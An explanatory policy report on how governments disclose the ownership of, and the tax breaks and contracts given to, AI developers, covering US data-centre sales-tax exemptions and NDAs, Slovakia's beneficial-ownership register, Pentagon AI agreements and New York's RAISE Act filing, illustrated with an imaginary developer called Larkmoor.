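The public sees little of what companies report. Their filings are confidential, and the Commission can let a merger go ahead without a reasoned decision if it has no concerns after a first review. If it opens an in-depth investigation, it publishes a summary, and later a version of its decision without business secrets. This is how outsiders learned in 2024 about the Commission's findings on e&, a telecoms company from the United Arab Emirates that was buying mobile networks in Bulgaria, Hungary, Serbia and Slovakia.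 The Commission found that e& had an unlimited guarantee from the Emirati state and approved the purchase on conditions that included removing the guarantee.

American subsidies also count as foreign money. If Larkmoor received a tax exemption from a US state for a data centre and then made a large European acquisition, it might have to report the exemption to officials in Brussels, even though people living near the data centre could not find out how much the exemption was worth.

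## Data-centre tax breaks and confidentiality agreements in the United States

No public body in the United States keeps a national list of the subsidies that states, counties and towns give to companies. Anyone who wants to know how much public support a data centre receives has to search state reports, annual accounts and council papers. The largest subsidy is often missing from all of these because it is tax that the state never collected.

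### How the exemption works

Most states charge buyers sales tax, and a matching use tax on goods they bring in from elsewhere. A company that fills a building with servers is the final buyer, so it would normally pay. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), a report for the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, lists what states typically exempt for data centres, including servers, racks, cooling systems, backup generators and even building materials.

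Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary AI developer, builds a data centre where the combined state and local sales tax rate is 6%, as in Loudoun County, Virginia. It promises to invest and hire above a legal minimum. Virtually every new data centre now meets these minimums, because most states set them when data centres were far smaller. Once the state certifies the site, Larkmoor saves $300 million in tax on $5 billion of equipment. Servers wear out in two to five years and the exemption covers their replacements, so Larkmoor saves again each time it replaces them. When LeRoy and Tarczynska wrote, no state limited how much one company could save, and six states had set no end date for the exemption. The certificate typically covers the local share of the tax too, whether or not the county agrees.

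If legislators gave Larkmoor a $300 million grant, they would have to find the money and put it in the budget. With an exemption, the seller leaves the tax off the invoice. Officials can work out the cost only if Larkmoor reports what it bought, and some states neither require such reports nor assign any agency to add them up.

States therefore rely on estimates, which have been badly wrong. The later figures for Ohio and Georgia below come from a 2026 Good Jobs First release that AutoInformed reprinted. Georgia's earlier figure is calculated from the release's statement that the state raised its estimate by 664%. The other figures come from LeRoy and Tarczynska.

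| State | Year | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Fiscal 2025 | $130 million | $1 billion |
| Virginia | Fiscal 2022 | $81 million | $411 million |
| Ohio | 2025 | $127 million | $1.6 billion |
| Georgia | Fiscal 2026 | About $330 million | $2.5 billion |

Virginia changed its method between the two figures, and Ohio's figures may not cover exactly the same 12 months. Even so, legislators in all four states were working with numbers that turned out to be several times too low.

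If the cloud company buys the servers and rents them to Larkmoor, the exemption goes to the cloud company. Larkmoor may pay less as a result, but it would not appear even on a complete list of recipients.

### Names and amounts

In November 2025, Good Jobs First found that at least 36 states had subsidies specifically for data centres, but only 11 disclosed which companies received them (Route Fifty, *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds*, 2025). Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, did not disclose the recipients. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) lists 14 states that did not disclose their losses from data-centre tax breaks as of April 2026, including Indiana, Louisiana and North Carolina. Illinois has published its losses, which have risen sharply, and its number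 of exempt projects grew from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024 (Fortune, 2026).

Indiana was on both lists because it named the companies but did not say what they saved. In 2024 its analysts said they could not publish a total without breaching taxpayer confidentiality, because too few companies had claimed the exemption. Seven companies had approval, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google. The state has since disclosed a loss of $655 million as of 2025. Amazon received more than 83% of that year's benefit. Focal News' *Indiana Data Centers Skirt $825 Million in State Taxes, Report Finds* (2026) gives a newer figure of at least $825 million since 2019, from a state-commissioned report. Confidentiality rules like this hide the most when a subsidy goes to very few companies, which is when the public has most reason to ask about it.

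Publishing the total cost of a tax break can change policy even without naming the recipients. Ohio's governor paused the state's data-centre tax exemption for new applicants after the state released its 2025 cost. *Data center tax breaks cost Ohio schools* (Halbert, 2026) reports that this cost exceeded the state's annual gap in education funding. Illinois, Nebraska and Massachusetts also paused or ended access to their incentives in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters.

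State auditors disagree about what the public gets in return. In November 2026 Virginia's legislative audit commission put the cost of the state's exemption at $4.05 billion over five years, according to Scott's *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years* (2026). The commission found that each $1 million of uncollected tax generated 29 jobs and added $6 million to the state's economy. A month later auditors in Washington State found that an exemption for urban data centres had cost $42.4 million, or about $800,000 for each of the 53 permanent jobs it created, and had produced no new data centres, according to Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026). Virginia's job count probably includes construction workers and suppliers.

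According to a Good Jobs First summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals*, the few states that have calculated their return lose between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar in tax breaks. A state can lose money even if its economy grows by more than the tax break, because only part of the gain comes back as tax. If Virginia's economy gained $6 million for each $1 million in tax breaks, the state would have to collect about 17 cents in tax on every extra dollar to break even, which is more than states usually collect.

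National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that these exemptions are not subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, for good reason, and servers are business equipment. If so, the billions in the table are not a meaningful cost, since the state was never going to tax these purchases. The argument is reasonable for servers but weaker for building materials, on which ordinary developers usually pay tax. It is also about whether the exemption should exist, so a state that accepts it could still publish who uses the exemption and how much they save.

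### GASB Statement 77 and its gaps

The Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB) is a private body that writes the accounting rules for American state and local governments. GASB's *Tax Abatement Disclosures* (2015), usually called Statement 77, requires governments to report in the notes to their annual accounts how much revenue they gave up through tax abatements. It defines a tax abatement as an agreement in which a government promises to forgo tax it is entitled to, and a person or company promises to do something afterwards that benefits the government or its citizens.

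The notes must describe each major programme, the tax involved, who qualifies, any terms for recovering the money and the total revenue lost that year, but they need not name recipients. Users of public accounts told GASB's researchers that names were important, though slightly less so than other details. GASB also worried that a list of 50 agreements would overwhelm readers, so it lets governments report totals by programme. That concern is fair for a city with hundreds of agreements, but it is a poor reason to combine the figures for Indiana's seven data-centre companies.

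Analysts disagree about whether Statement 77 covers data-centre tax breaks. LeRoy and Tarczynska say it does, because the state agrees to give up revenue and the company agrees to invest or hire. But even Good Jobs First's *Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB) Statement No. 77 on Tax Abatement Disclosures* accepts that the rule leaves out general sales-tax exemptions on business inputs, and the National Taxpayers Union puts the data-centre exemptions in that category. The answer depends on whether the company made a promise first. A state that certifies Larkmoor in return for a promise to hire 50 people has probably made an abatement agreement. A state that exempts every server, or rewards Larkmoor only after it has built the data centre, probably has not, so a state can avoid the disclosure rule by asking for no promise in return.

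Governments that do fall under the rule have several ways to report little:

- **Confidentiality.** A government may omit anything that the law forbids it to disclose, provided it describes what it left out and cites the law. Wen and LeRoy (2021), in *Revealing the True Costs of Tax Incentives*, report that Georgia withheld the cost of three large programmes because each had few recipients. Mississippi had the same problem and published a combined total for its three programmes.
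- **Size.** The rule does not apply to "immaterial" items, and governments decide for themselves what is immaterial.
- **Compensation.** Some governments report no loss because another government made up the money. Wen and LeRoy checked the 2019 accounts of 90% of California's roughly 1,000 school districts and found one note on abatements, although the state had paid districts more than $100 million that year to offset property-tax exemptions.
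- **Late data.** Some say that the figures were not ready in time, and say it again the next year.

*Disclosure of Tax Abatement* (Frank, Guo and Cong, 2024) examined state accounts for 2017 to 2021 and found only aggregate totals, with little analysis of costs and benefits. Washington State does better by estimating the loss for each local government, but its spreadsheet shows a "D" where the figure is confidential (Washington State Department of Revenue, *Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB) Statement No. 77*). GASB cannot fine a state that ignores Statement No. 77, and Good Jobs First believes that most of the 14 states that do not disclose their losses are breaking the rule.

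An entry in the EU's state-aid database shows which company received how much, but even a perfect Statement 77 note would give only the total for the programme. GASB wrote the rule mainly to help readers judge a government's finances, and the total may well be enough for a bond analyst.

### Beaver Dam, Wisconsin

Residents usually want to know about a data centre before their council approves it, but confidentiality agreements make this harder. Officials who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) promise not to share what the developer tells them. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* counts NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing or proposed data centre.

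Meta, which trains its own general-purpose AI models, is building a data-centre complex the size of 12 football fields in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000 people. An investigation by the newsroom Wisconsin Watch, carried by WPR, reported that local officials had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that two shell companies stood in for Meta. The city council held votes connected with the project without mentioning a data centre. The first announcement came after 14 months, and residents learned that the company was Meta only in late 2025.

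Until the announcement, a resident could have followed the council's votes without knowing there was anything to object to. Even then, Meta was not named, so nobody could look up how much water and electricity its other sites used, or whether it had kept its promises to other towns. Wisconsin is one of the 11 states that name the recipients of the tax exemption, but the council has usually voted by the time a company is listed. The public learned what the exemption might cost because a state senator asked. The state's fiscal bureau projected that four planned data-centre projects would cost Wisconsin $1.5 billion in tax revenue during construction and $269 million a year afterwards.

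Beaver Dam is not an extreme case. In Claremore, Oklahoma, the city manager signed an agreement with a data-centre developer on 16 February 2024, and the public heard about the project, code-named Project Mustang, on 5 January 2026, almost 23 months later. According to The Frontier, the agreement covered everything the developer told the city, whether or not it was marked confidential, and the agreement's existence was also confidential. The Frontier also found that the city manager had advised the developer to speak privately with members of the local tax incentive district before holding a public meeting.

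One data-centre non-disclosure agreement in Alabama required city officials to destroy records, Inside Climate News reported in *Alabama Data Center Non-Disclosure Agreement Required City Officials to Destroy Records*. Such a requirement could keep the talks quiet at the time and also defeat later requests for public documents.

In Louisiana, the agreements forbid officials to reveal even the company's name, and they have kept information from some legislators. State representative Danny McCormick told Type Investigations (2026) that he had not known about Amazon's data centre in his own parish before it was publicly announced, nor that other local legislators had signed agreements. He thought nobody had asked him to sign because "they know my feelings on it".

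### Reasons for secrecy, and the replies

Companies have reasons to keep early talks private, most obviously the price of land, since a farmer who learns that a trillion-dollar company needs his field will ask for more. The Star Tribune found that eight Minnesota cities and two counties had signed confidentiality agreements. Companies and some city officials told the newspaper that privacy lets them work on designs that suit the community, protects business plans from competitors and prevents speculation about unfinished plans. Tom's Hardware reports in *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* that some developers also say they need to avoid "running afoul of insider trading rules". Operators may add that a data centre is a target for sabotage.

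Most of these reasons for confidentiality stop applying early in a project. Once a company has signed options to buy the land, the farmer's asking price no longer matters. Competitors might learn something from a project's electricity demand, but much less from a company's name on a planning application. Insider trading is a more serious concern for a small listed developer, whose share price can move on a single contract, than for Meta, and a public announcement removes the concern. Security is a good reason to withhold floor plans, but it cannot justify hiding who owns a building the size of 12 football fields, because people will know the owner once it opens.

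A town is in a harder position than a company, because it may lose the project if it insists on openness and the next town does not. An official who believes in the project will therefore probably sign a confidentiality agreement. This gives towns good reason to want a state law that binds their rivals as well. McCormick gave a less generous explanation for the secrecy, saying that companies don't want "the little people" to find out until the deal is done.

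Innis (2026), in *To NDA Or Not To NDA Your Data Center Proposal?*, reports that local backlash has made some developers reconsider how they use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) found that residents of Boyce, Louisiana, distrusted their own leaders because of the secrecy after the developer Applied Digital negotiated there under NDAs.

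States have also begun to ban confidentiality agreements, according to Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*. Public Citizen, the consumer group that published *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, is urging more states to limit them, and the AI Now Institute wants towns to pass their own ordinances.

A ban on NDAs alone would probably achieve less than its supporters hope. Wisconsin Watch looked at seven large projects, together worth more than $57 billion, and found NDAs in only four, but officials also kept the other three quiet. In DeForest, a suburb of Madison, they worked on a $12 billion data centre for months before announcing it. A rule barring councils from voting on land, tax or utilities for a project until they have published the company's name would cover projects with and without NDAs.

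LeRoy and Tarczynska want states to disclose the "ultimate beneficial owner" of every exempt facility, which would stop companies from hiding behind shell companies. Taken literally, though, the term means a human being. For Beaver Dam, the state would name Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, and residents would guess that the facility was Meta's. For a developer with less famous owners, residents could get the name of an investor they had never heard of, so the rule should also require the name of the parent company.

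## Ownership disclosure as a condition of public contracts

When a state gives a data centre a tax break, it makes no payment, so officials have few occasions to ask who is behind the project. With a public contract, they can ask when they sign it and again when they approve payments. Slovakia uses both occasions. Since 2017, companies seeking substantial public money there have first had to enter a public register and name their beneficial owners.

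### Slovakia's register of public-sector partners

*Zákon o registri partnerov verejného sektora* (Zbierka zákonov, 2016), as amended in 2019, covers more than suppliers. Anyone who receives state aid, public property, or money from the state, a town or most EU funds is a "partner of the public sector". Subcontractors are also partners if they know or should know that their work is part of a public contract.

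Recipients do not have to register for one-off payments of €100,000 or less, or for repeated payments under one contract that total €250,000 or less. They must register for any state aid that officials cannot value.

Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary AI developer, sells the Slovak tax office access to its models for €100,000 a year over three years. Because the contract is worth €300,000, Larkmoor must be in the register before anyone signs. If the office instead signed two contracts for €150,000 each, both payable in instalments, Larkmoor could stay out. Taylor Wessing (2019), a law firm's note on that year's amendment, confirms that the value "does not add up from different contracts among the same parties". This rule is simpler for small suppliers, but it also makes it easy for a friendly official to split a contract so that a company avoids registering.

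Banks and public bodies do not have to register. Companies listed on a regulated stock market, and subsidiaries they wholly own and control, name their directors instead of their owners.

To register, a company must hire a lawyer, notary, bank, auditor or tax adviser with an office in Slovakia to find its beneficial owners and file their names. This "authorised person", as the law calls it, must gather all the available information and judge it without taking instructions from the client. Nobody with personal or financial ties to the company can do the job.

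The authorised person also writes a verification document, which explains what information they used to identify the owners, describes the company's ownership and management structure, and names any Slovak public officials in it. The register publishes this document, and by law doing so does not breach trade or banking secrecy. Slovakia also requires a repeated status check, which Britain's register still lacks. The authorised person must repeat the check at the end of each year. Unless there has been a check in the past six months, they must also repeat it shortly before a new contract and before the company receives more than €1 million within 30 days.

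According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the Slovak definition of a beneficial owner also assumes that relatives act together. Relatives whose individual stakes fall below the threshold can therefore still count as beneficial owners.

### Who has to prove what

The district court in Žilina keeps the register, and anyone can ask it to examine an entry. The request must describe facts that give reason to doubt the entry, but need not prove it wrong. Once the court opens a case, the company has to prove that its entry is true and complete. If it fails, the court removes the company from the register, unless the breach is trivial, and the company cannot appeal. The court finishes the case even if the company leaves the register before it ends.

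The person who raised the doubt is not a party to the case but can read the court file, submit documents and suggest evidence. A whistleblower who works for the company can ask for protection and may receive a reward.

In Britain, Reyes could hide her stake in Larkmoor behind a cousin, and an outsider who suspected this could not demand to see their private agreement. In Slovakia, the outsider would need only a reason for doubt, such as evidence that the cousin is a schoolteacher who could never have paid for the shares. Larkmoor would then have to explain where the money came from, and would lose if it said nothing. It might still win with good paperwork, since the court does not require certainty.

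The penalties reach almost everyone involved:

| Who | For what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The company | False or incomplete owners, or a late update | A fine equal to what it gained, or €10,000 to €1 million if the gain is unclear |
| Its directors | The same | €10,000 to €100,000, for which they are jointly liable |
| The authorised person | The same | Liable for the directors' fine, unless they prove that they took professional care |
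| The authorised person | Acting despite a conflict of interest | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| The beneficial owner | Not telling the company within 15 days of learning that they are one | Up to €10,000 |
| Whoever signs a contract with an unregistered partner | Signing it | €1,000 to €100,000 |

A company that the court removes from the register cannot return for two years, and the public body can withdraw from the contract. The decision also disqualifies the company's directors under Slovakia's commercial code. A company cannot easily dismiss a fine equal to its gain as a business expense. The client chooses and pays the authorised person, which gives that person a reason to please the client. Liability is meant to outweigh this incentive, but €100,000 may not worry a large law firm much.

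### The Czech prime minister's trusts

Andrej Babiš founded Agrofert, a Czech farming and chemicals group that also owned a newspaper publisher. According to Open Ownership, he put the company into two trusts controlled by his wife and his lawyer in 2017 to comply with new conflict-of-interest rules. He became prime minister later that year and maintained that Agrofert was no longer his.

The Czech ownership register was closed to the public, but Agrofert also appeared in Slovakia's, where the Czech branch of Transparency International looked it up in June 2018. Transparency International's *Andrej Babiš is our controlling person (beneficial owner), says Agrofert* describes an entry that named five people. Babiš could remove the other four, and nobody could remove him. Transparency International's *European Commission audit report finds Czech Prime Minister has conflict of interest* adds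 that he was the sole beneficiary of the two trusts that owned all of Agrofert's shares.

A reader would have learned little from the five names alone, since four of those people had no lasting power. The finding depended on knowing who could dismiss whom. Open Ownership later used the verification document, among other sources, to draw a diagram of the structure. Transparency International EU contrasts the case with the Panama Papers, where the information came out through a leak.

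The campaigners first complained to the Czech municipality that handled such cases and then, in September 2018, to the European Commission. By December, according to Transparency International EU's *European Commission needs to move quickly on Andrej Babiš’ conflicts of interest* (2018), the Commission's lawyers had agreed in a leaked opinion that there was a conflict of interest. Agrofert had received €82 million from the EU's structural and investment funds. The Commission confirmed the conflict in 2020, as Transparency International later noted, and a Czech court refused Agrofert's request to restart the subsidies that officials had paused.

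Babiš lost office in 2021 and returned as prime minister on 9 December 2025. In February 2026 he moved the Agrofert shares into a new trust, RSVP Trust. Transparency International complained again in May, and in September the Commission suspended the deadline for a payment of €3.18 million for six months. Respekt's *Transparency International* (2026) reports that the Commission concluded the new trust does not resolve the conflict of interest. The trust's possible beneficiaries are Babiš's descendants, and the Commission believes he has information about the trust's holdings. Babiš insists that he does not own the trust, and Agrofert believes it acted lawfully.

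According to Agris.cz's *EK kvůli Babišovi pozastavila část dotací Agrofertu* (2026), the Commission also asked Czech officials not to claim EU money for any operation since Babiš's return that involved companies he controls or is linked to, inside or outside the trust. Direct farm payments continue because the Commission sees little risk that a prime minister could influence them. Euractiv's *L'UE suspend 3,18 millions d'euros de subventions agricoles accordées à Agrofert* quotes the Czech paying agency as calling the suspension a temporary procedural measure, not a final decision.

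The Agrofert case shows how useful an open register can be to people in a neighbouring country. It is often cited as proof that public registers work, but Agrofert's filing was accurate, so the case provides little evidence of how well the Slovak system would detect a deliberately false one. Fear of liability may have made the filing honest, though nobody can tell that from a single entry.

### What a bidder can keep secret

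The winner of a public contract usually wants to keep parts of its bid confidential from its rivals. The Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on such confidentiality claims on 17 November 2022, five days before it struck down public access to ownership registers.

In 2019, Poland's water authority invited bids for the environmental management of several river basins. Price counted for 40% of the score, the design of the projects for 42% and the method of carrying them out for 18%. Antea, a consortium, offered a lower price than CDM Smith but scored worse on quality and lost. It went to the appeal body and asked to see its rivals' submissions, including their past contracts, experts, subcontractors and designs. The authority had accepted the rivals' claims that all this was secret. It argued, for example, that competitors would poach any experts whose names were disclosed.

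Polish law required publication of everything in a bid except trade secrets. According to the appeal body, officials accepted almost any claim that something was a trade secret. In *C-54/21 Antea Polska and Others v. Państwowe Gospodarstwo Wodne Wody Polskie* (2022), the CJEU rejected both the law and this practice. The law went too far because it left officials no room to protect information that falls short of a trade secret but whose release would harm fair competition or a bidder's legitimate interests (paragraphs 62 and 63). The practice was wrong because a bidder's claim does not bind the authority, which must require the bidder to show that the information is confidential (paragraph 65).

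The Court then went through the kinds of information Antea wanted:

- **Past contracts and references.** A bidder cannot keep these secret as a whole, because experience is not normally a secret.
- **Names of experts and subcontractors.** The authority may withhold these if the bidder has plausibly built a team whose combination has commercial value. It must still disclose the essentials of their qualifications and how much of the work subcontractors will do.
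- **Designs and methods.** The authority may withhold the details but not the essential content, since a losing bidder could otherwise hardly challenge the score.

If officials refuse full access, they can summarise the information or ask the winning bidder for a version without the secrets. If they wrongly withhold something, the time limit for a new challenge starts only when the losing bidder has seen it, according to the CJEU's press release *The protection of confidentiality in the field of public procurement* (2022).

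The judgment's test is easy to apply to owners, although the judgment is not about them. If Larkmoor bid for a contract and marked its list of shareholders confidential, the public body would have to ask what commercial value the names had beyond that contract. Larkmoor might struggle to answer, but it could much more easily justify keeping the price it pays the cloud company secret. It might even be able to withhold the cloud company's name, since the company is a subcontractor, although rivals would learn the subcontractor's share of the work.

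These rights belong to losing bidders, though, and not to journalists or voters. Public buyers can already look up a bidder's owners in the EU's closed registers, so the dispute is about whether to publish the names. Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers* (2023) argues that governments should at least publish the owners of companies that receive public funds, because the 2022 ruling accepted transparency where there is a link with public institutions.

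Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement, is more doubtful. In *New CJEU case law against excessive disclosure*, he points out that the judges relied on an earlier Lithuanian case about people who ran establishments that received public funds. Even there, the Court found it disproportionate to publish most of their declarations of private interests online. He concludes that governments should separate collecting ownership data from publishing them, with different levels of access for different readers. Public money therefore strengthens the case for disclosure but isn't always enough to justify it. Slovakia's register is more open to this objection than it needs to be, because it normally prints an owner's home address and full date of birth, neither of which was needed to find Babiš.

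### What American contractors must report

The standard rules for federal contracts in the United States ask bidders a narrower question, which is whether another entity owns or controls them. A bidder that answers yes must name its immediate owner, which directly controls it, and its highest-level owner, the entity at the top of the chain, which no other entity controls. The rules don't set a percentage of ownership that counts as control, but signs of control include shared managers, staff or premises.

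Both answers are entities, so the chain can end without reaching a person. The chain for Google's government sales subsidiary would stop at Alphabet, although Alphabet's two founders hold most of its votes. Larkmoor would have nothing to report, because Reyes's investment company has 21% of the votes, which is not control, and the founder who controls Larkmoor is a person, not an entity.

The answers help officials add up spending by corporate group, and most are public. Anyone can look up a contractor and its parent company in the government's supplier database and on its spending website. The answers are much less useful against deliberate concealment. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 32 defence cases involving contractors with opaque ownership. In one, an ineligible foreign manufacturer supplied defective parts that led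 the military to ground at least 47 fighter aircraft.

Companies that need access to classified information face a much closer review for foreign ownership, control or influence. They must answer ten questions on a form for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. They must report foreign holders of 5% or more of any class of their shares, foreigners who can influence the choice of directors, contracts with and debts to foreigners, and any large share of their income that comes from foreigners. They must also report when nominees hold 10% or more of their voting shares.

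Suppose that Reyes is Spanish, the founder is American and the cloud company is Japanese. The two sets of questions would produce very different pictures of Larkmoor:

| Holder | Standard contract question | Form for classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes's investment company | Not named | Reported as a foreign stake above 5% |
| The founder | Not named | Not reported as a foreign interest |
| The cloud company | Not named | Reported as a foreign lender and supplier |

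The form for classified work reveals the cloud company, even though the company holds no shares or votes, because the form also covers debts and contracts. It would not reveal the company if the company were American.

The agency can approve a company with foreign investors if their influence is limited. If an investor has little influence, a board resolution that keeps it away from classified information may be enough. If a foreign owner controls the company, the owner may have to transfer its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances. The public cannot see the form or, usually, the arrangements that follow, because the government treats them as confidential business information. A journalist can therefore learn the name of a developer's parent company, if it has one, but not whether a foreign lender has influence over the developer.

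In 2019 Congress told the Defense Department to extend this kind of review to unclassified contracts above $5 million. But the law generally exempts commercial products and services, which could well include subscriptions to AI models.

### The Pentagon's agreements with four developers

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the companies would help develop AI workflows for important national security missions.

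The Defense Department described OpenAI's deal as a prototype "other transaction" agreement in its contract notice, and Anthropic used the same term when it announced its own. Congress created this type of agreement so that the military could work with companies that find ordinary procurement too slow and burdensome. The standard federal contract rules, including the question about immediate and highest-level owners, do not apply to it. The companies will usually have answered that question when they registered as suppliers, but the agreement does not depend on it. If a prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the department can follow it with a production contract without inviting new bids.

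The public learned the companies' names, the maximum contract value and a general description of the work. In its notice on OpenAI, the department also disclosed that it had committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1% of the maximum. This figure was useful because newspapers tend to report the maximum.

Anyone who wanted more had to use the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to ask for federal records, with exceptions. One exception, specific to these agreements, lets the department withhold proposals for five years, along with business plans and technical information that companies submitted in confidence. A broader exception covers confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information can qualify if a company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. This test is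 easier for companies to meet than the one in *Antea Polska*, which requires a bidder to show that its information deserves protection. A private developer's list of shareholders would probably qualify easily.

The signed agreements are not on the five-year list, but the news site The Intercept still had to sue to get them. In September 2026, about 14 months after the awards, it published the records it had obtained of all four companies' work with the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports on these records. A companion article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), describes the military's wish for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Outsiders who care about influence between a developer and the military, in either direction, learn more from a term like that than from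 a list of shareholders.

By then the four companies' positions had diverged. On 31 August 2026 the department added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its internal AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Early in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department had declared it a supply-chain risk. On 11 September, Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) reported that officials were about to finish moving classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies.

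Congress wrote the supply-chain power mainly to address foreign sabotage, the same worry behind the ownership form. The dispute with Anthropic was about how the customer could use the product and had nothing to do with who owned the company. A government that can drop a supplier over terms of use could certainly drop one that refused to name its owners, though it is less certain that it would want to.

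### A condition that a developer can decline

A buyer can impose these conditions on firms, including foreign ones, without a general law on company transparency. A company that does not disclose its ownership loses the sale. Buyers' leverage is growing, at least in the United States, where Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in federal AI contracts.

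But a disclosure condition applies only to developers that sell to the state. A two-year ban on public work could bankrupt a Slovak road builder, but a frontier developer earns most of its money from private customers. Even at its full value, Anthropic's agreement was worth a twentieth of the $4 billion the company had promised to spend on Amazon's cloud.

The developer may not need to give up government users either, because it can reach them through another company. Anthropic announced in 2024 that American intelligence and defence agencies would get its models through Palantir, a software contractor, and Amazon. The standard American question covers only the bidder, so in a sale like that it would apply to the reseller's owners. Slovakia's rule on subcontractors would cover the developer if its share of the contract passed the threshold and it knew, or should have known, where its product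 was going.

A government's own need for the product also weakens the threat. Slovak law lets a public body withdraw from a contract with a company that the court has removed from the register, but does not require it to. A ministry can easily find another caterer, but if its staff had built two years of work around Larkmoor's models, and only a handful of companies made anything as good, it would be tempted to keep the contract.

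## New York's ownership filing for large frontier developers

A developer can avoid the disclosure conditions in a public contract by not bidding, but it has no such choice when a law covers every company in a jurisdiction. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021, and the Treasury later exempted almost every company it covered. New York has a much narrower law for companies that train the largest AI models. From 1 January 2027, they may not offer those models in the state until they have filed a list of their owners.

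### A federal register without the AI developers

The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. A beneficial owner was any individual who held at least 25% of the company or had "substantial control" over it, such as its chief executive. Companies began filing in January 2024.

Congress kept the register confidential. Federal agencies could search it for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work. State and local police needed a court's permission, and a bank could look up a customer only if the customer agreed. Journalists and investors had no access.

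Federal auditors studied a trial of the database in 2024, and Open Ownership's *comment on the United States Corporate Transparency Act interim final rule 2025* (2025) repeats their figures. About 100 staff from four agencies ran 1,700 searches in roughly six months or less, although only about 6 million of the expected 32 million companies had filed. Open Ownership takes this as a sign that officials found the database useful. This is weak evidence, since staff ran only about 17 searches each and could have run most of them out of curiosity, and the count does not show how many investigations the searches helped.

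In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted companies formed in the United States from filing. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still had to report, and they could leave out any American owners. Open Ownership estimated that the rule exempted more than 99% of the companies the act had covered. The Treasury argued that the vast majority of small businesses are legitimate. Open Ownership replied that simpler forms would have reduced the burden on them, and that the FATF, which had raised its rating of the United States in 2024 because of the act, would probably lower it again. The rule left the act in place, so a later rule could restore the wider duty to file.

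Restoring it would reveal nothing about the leading American AI developers, because the act exempted them from the start. It excluded any "large operating company", meaning one with more than 20 full-time staff in the United States, an office there and more than $5 million in American sales. OpenAI and Anthropic met all three criteria by the time the register opened. The act also excluded companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, such as Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, and their wholly owned subsidiaries.

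Congress exempted large companies because it was targeting shell companies, and a firm with staff, premises and tax returns is not one. But Open Ownership considers the exemption poorly founded because large companies also launder money, commit fraud and pay bribes. A simpler objection for AI developers is that the exemption leaves out large companies, when their size is the reason people want to know who controls them.

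### Who has to file in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, is mainly a safety law. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act's ownership filing requirement is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the scheme's running costs. The rule also covers large frontier developers that only make a model available to customers in the state.

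New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) sets two tests for a large frontier developer. The company must have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. It and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller.

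Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, earned $300 million last year, and its founder also controls a shipping firm that earned $250 million. Larkmoor has to file because the two companies are affiliates and their combined revenue is $550 million. Larkmoor's cloud provider earns far more than that, but its revenue counts only if it controls Larkmoor. The act does not define control, so Larkmoor's lawyers would have to decide whether a loan, a supply contract and a veto over a sale together amount to control.

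Revenue is an odd basis for deciding which developers must name their owners. A new laboratory that has raised $5 billion and sold almost nothing depends on its investors far more than a profitable one does, yet it would have to report only safety incidents, not who those investors are. The act as first passed defined large developers by computing instead of revenue, and would probably have included such a laboratory.

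Universities doing academic research are exempt, and so is Empire AI, a research computing consortium set up by the state.

Developers file with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates New York's banks and insurers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. On the same day, *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026) reported Governor Kathy Hochul's plan to start directing developers to register in November. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026), and developers have until 1 January to register.

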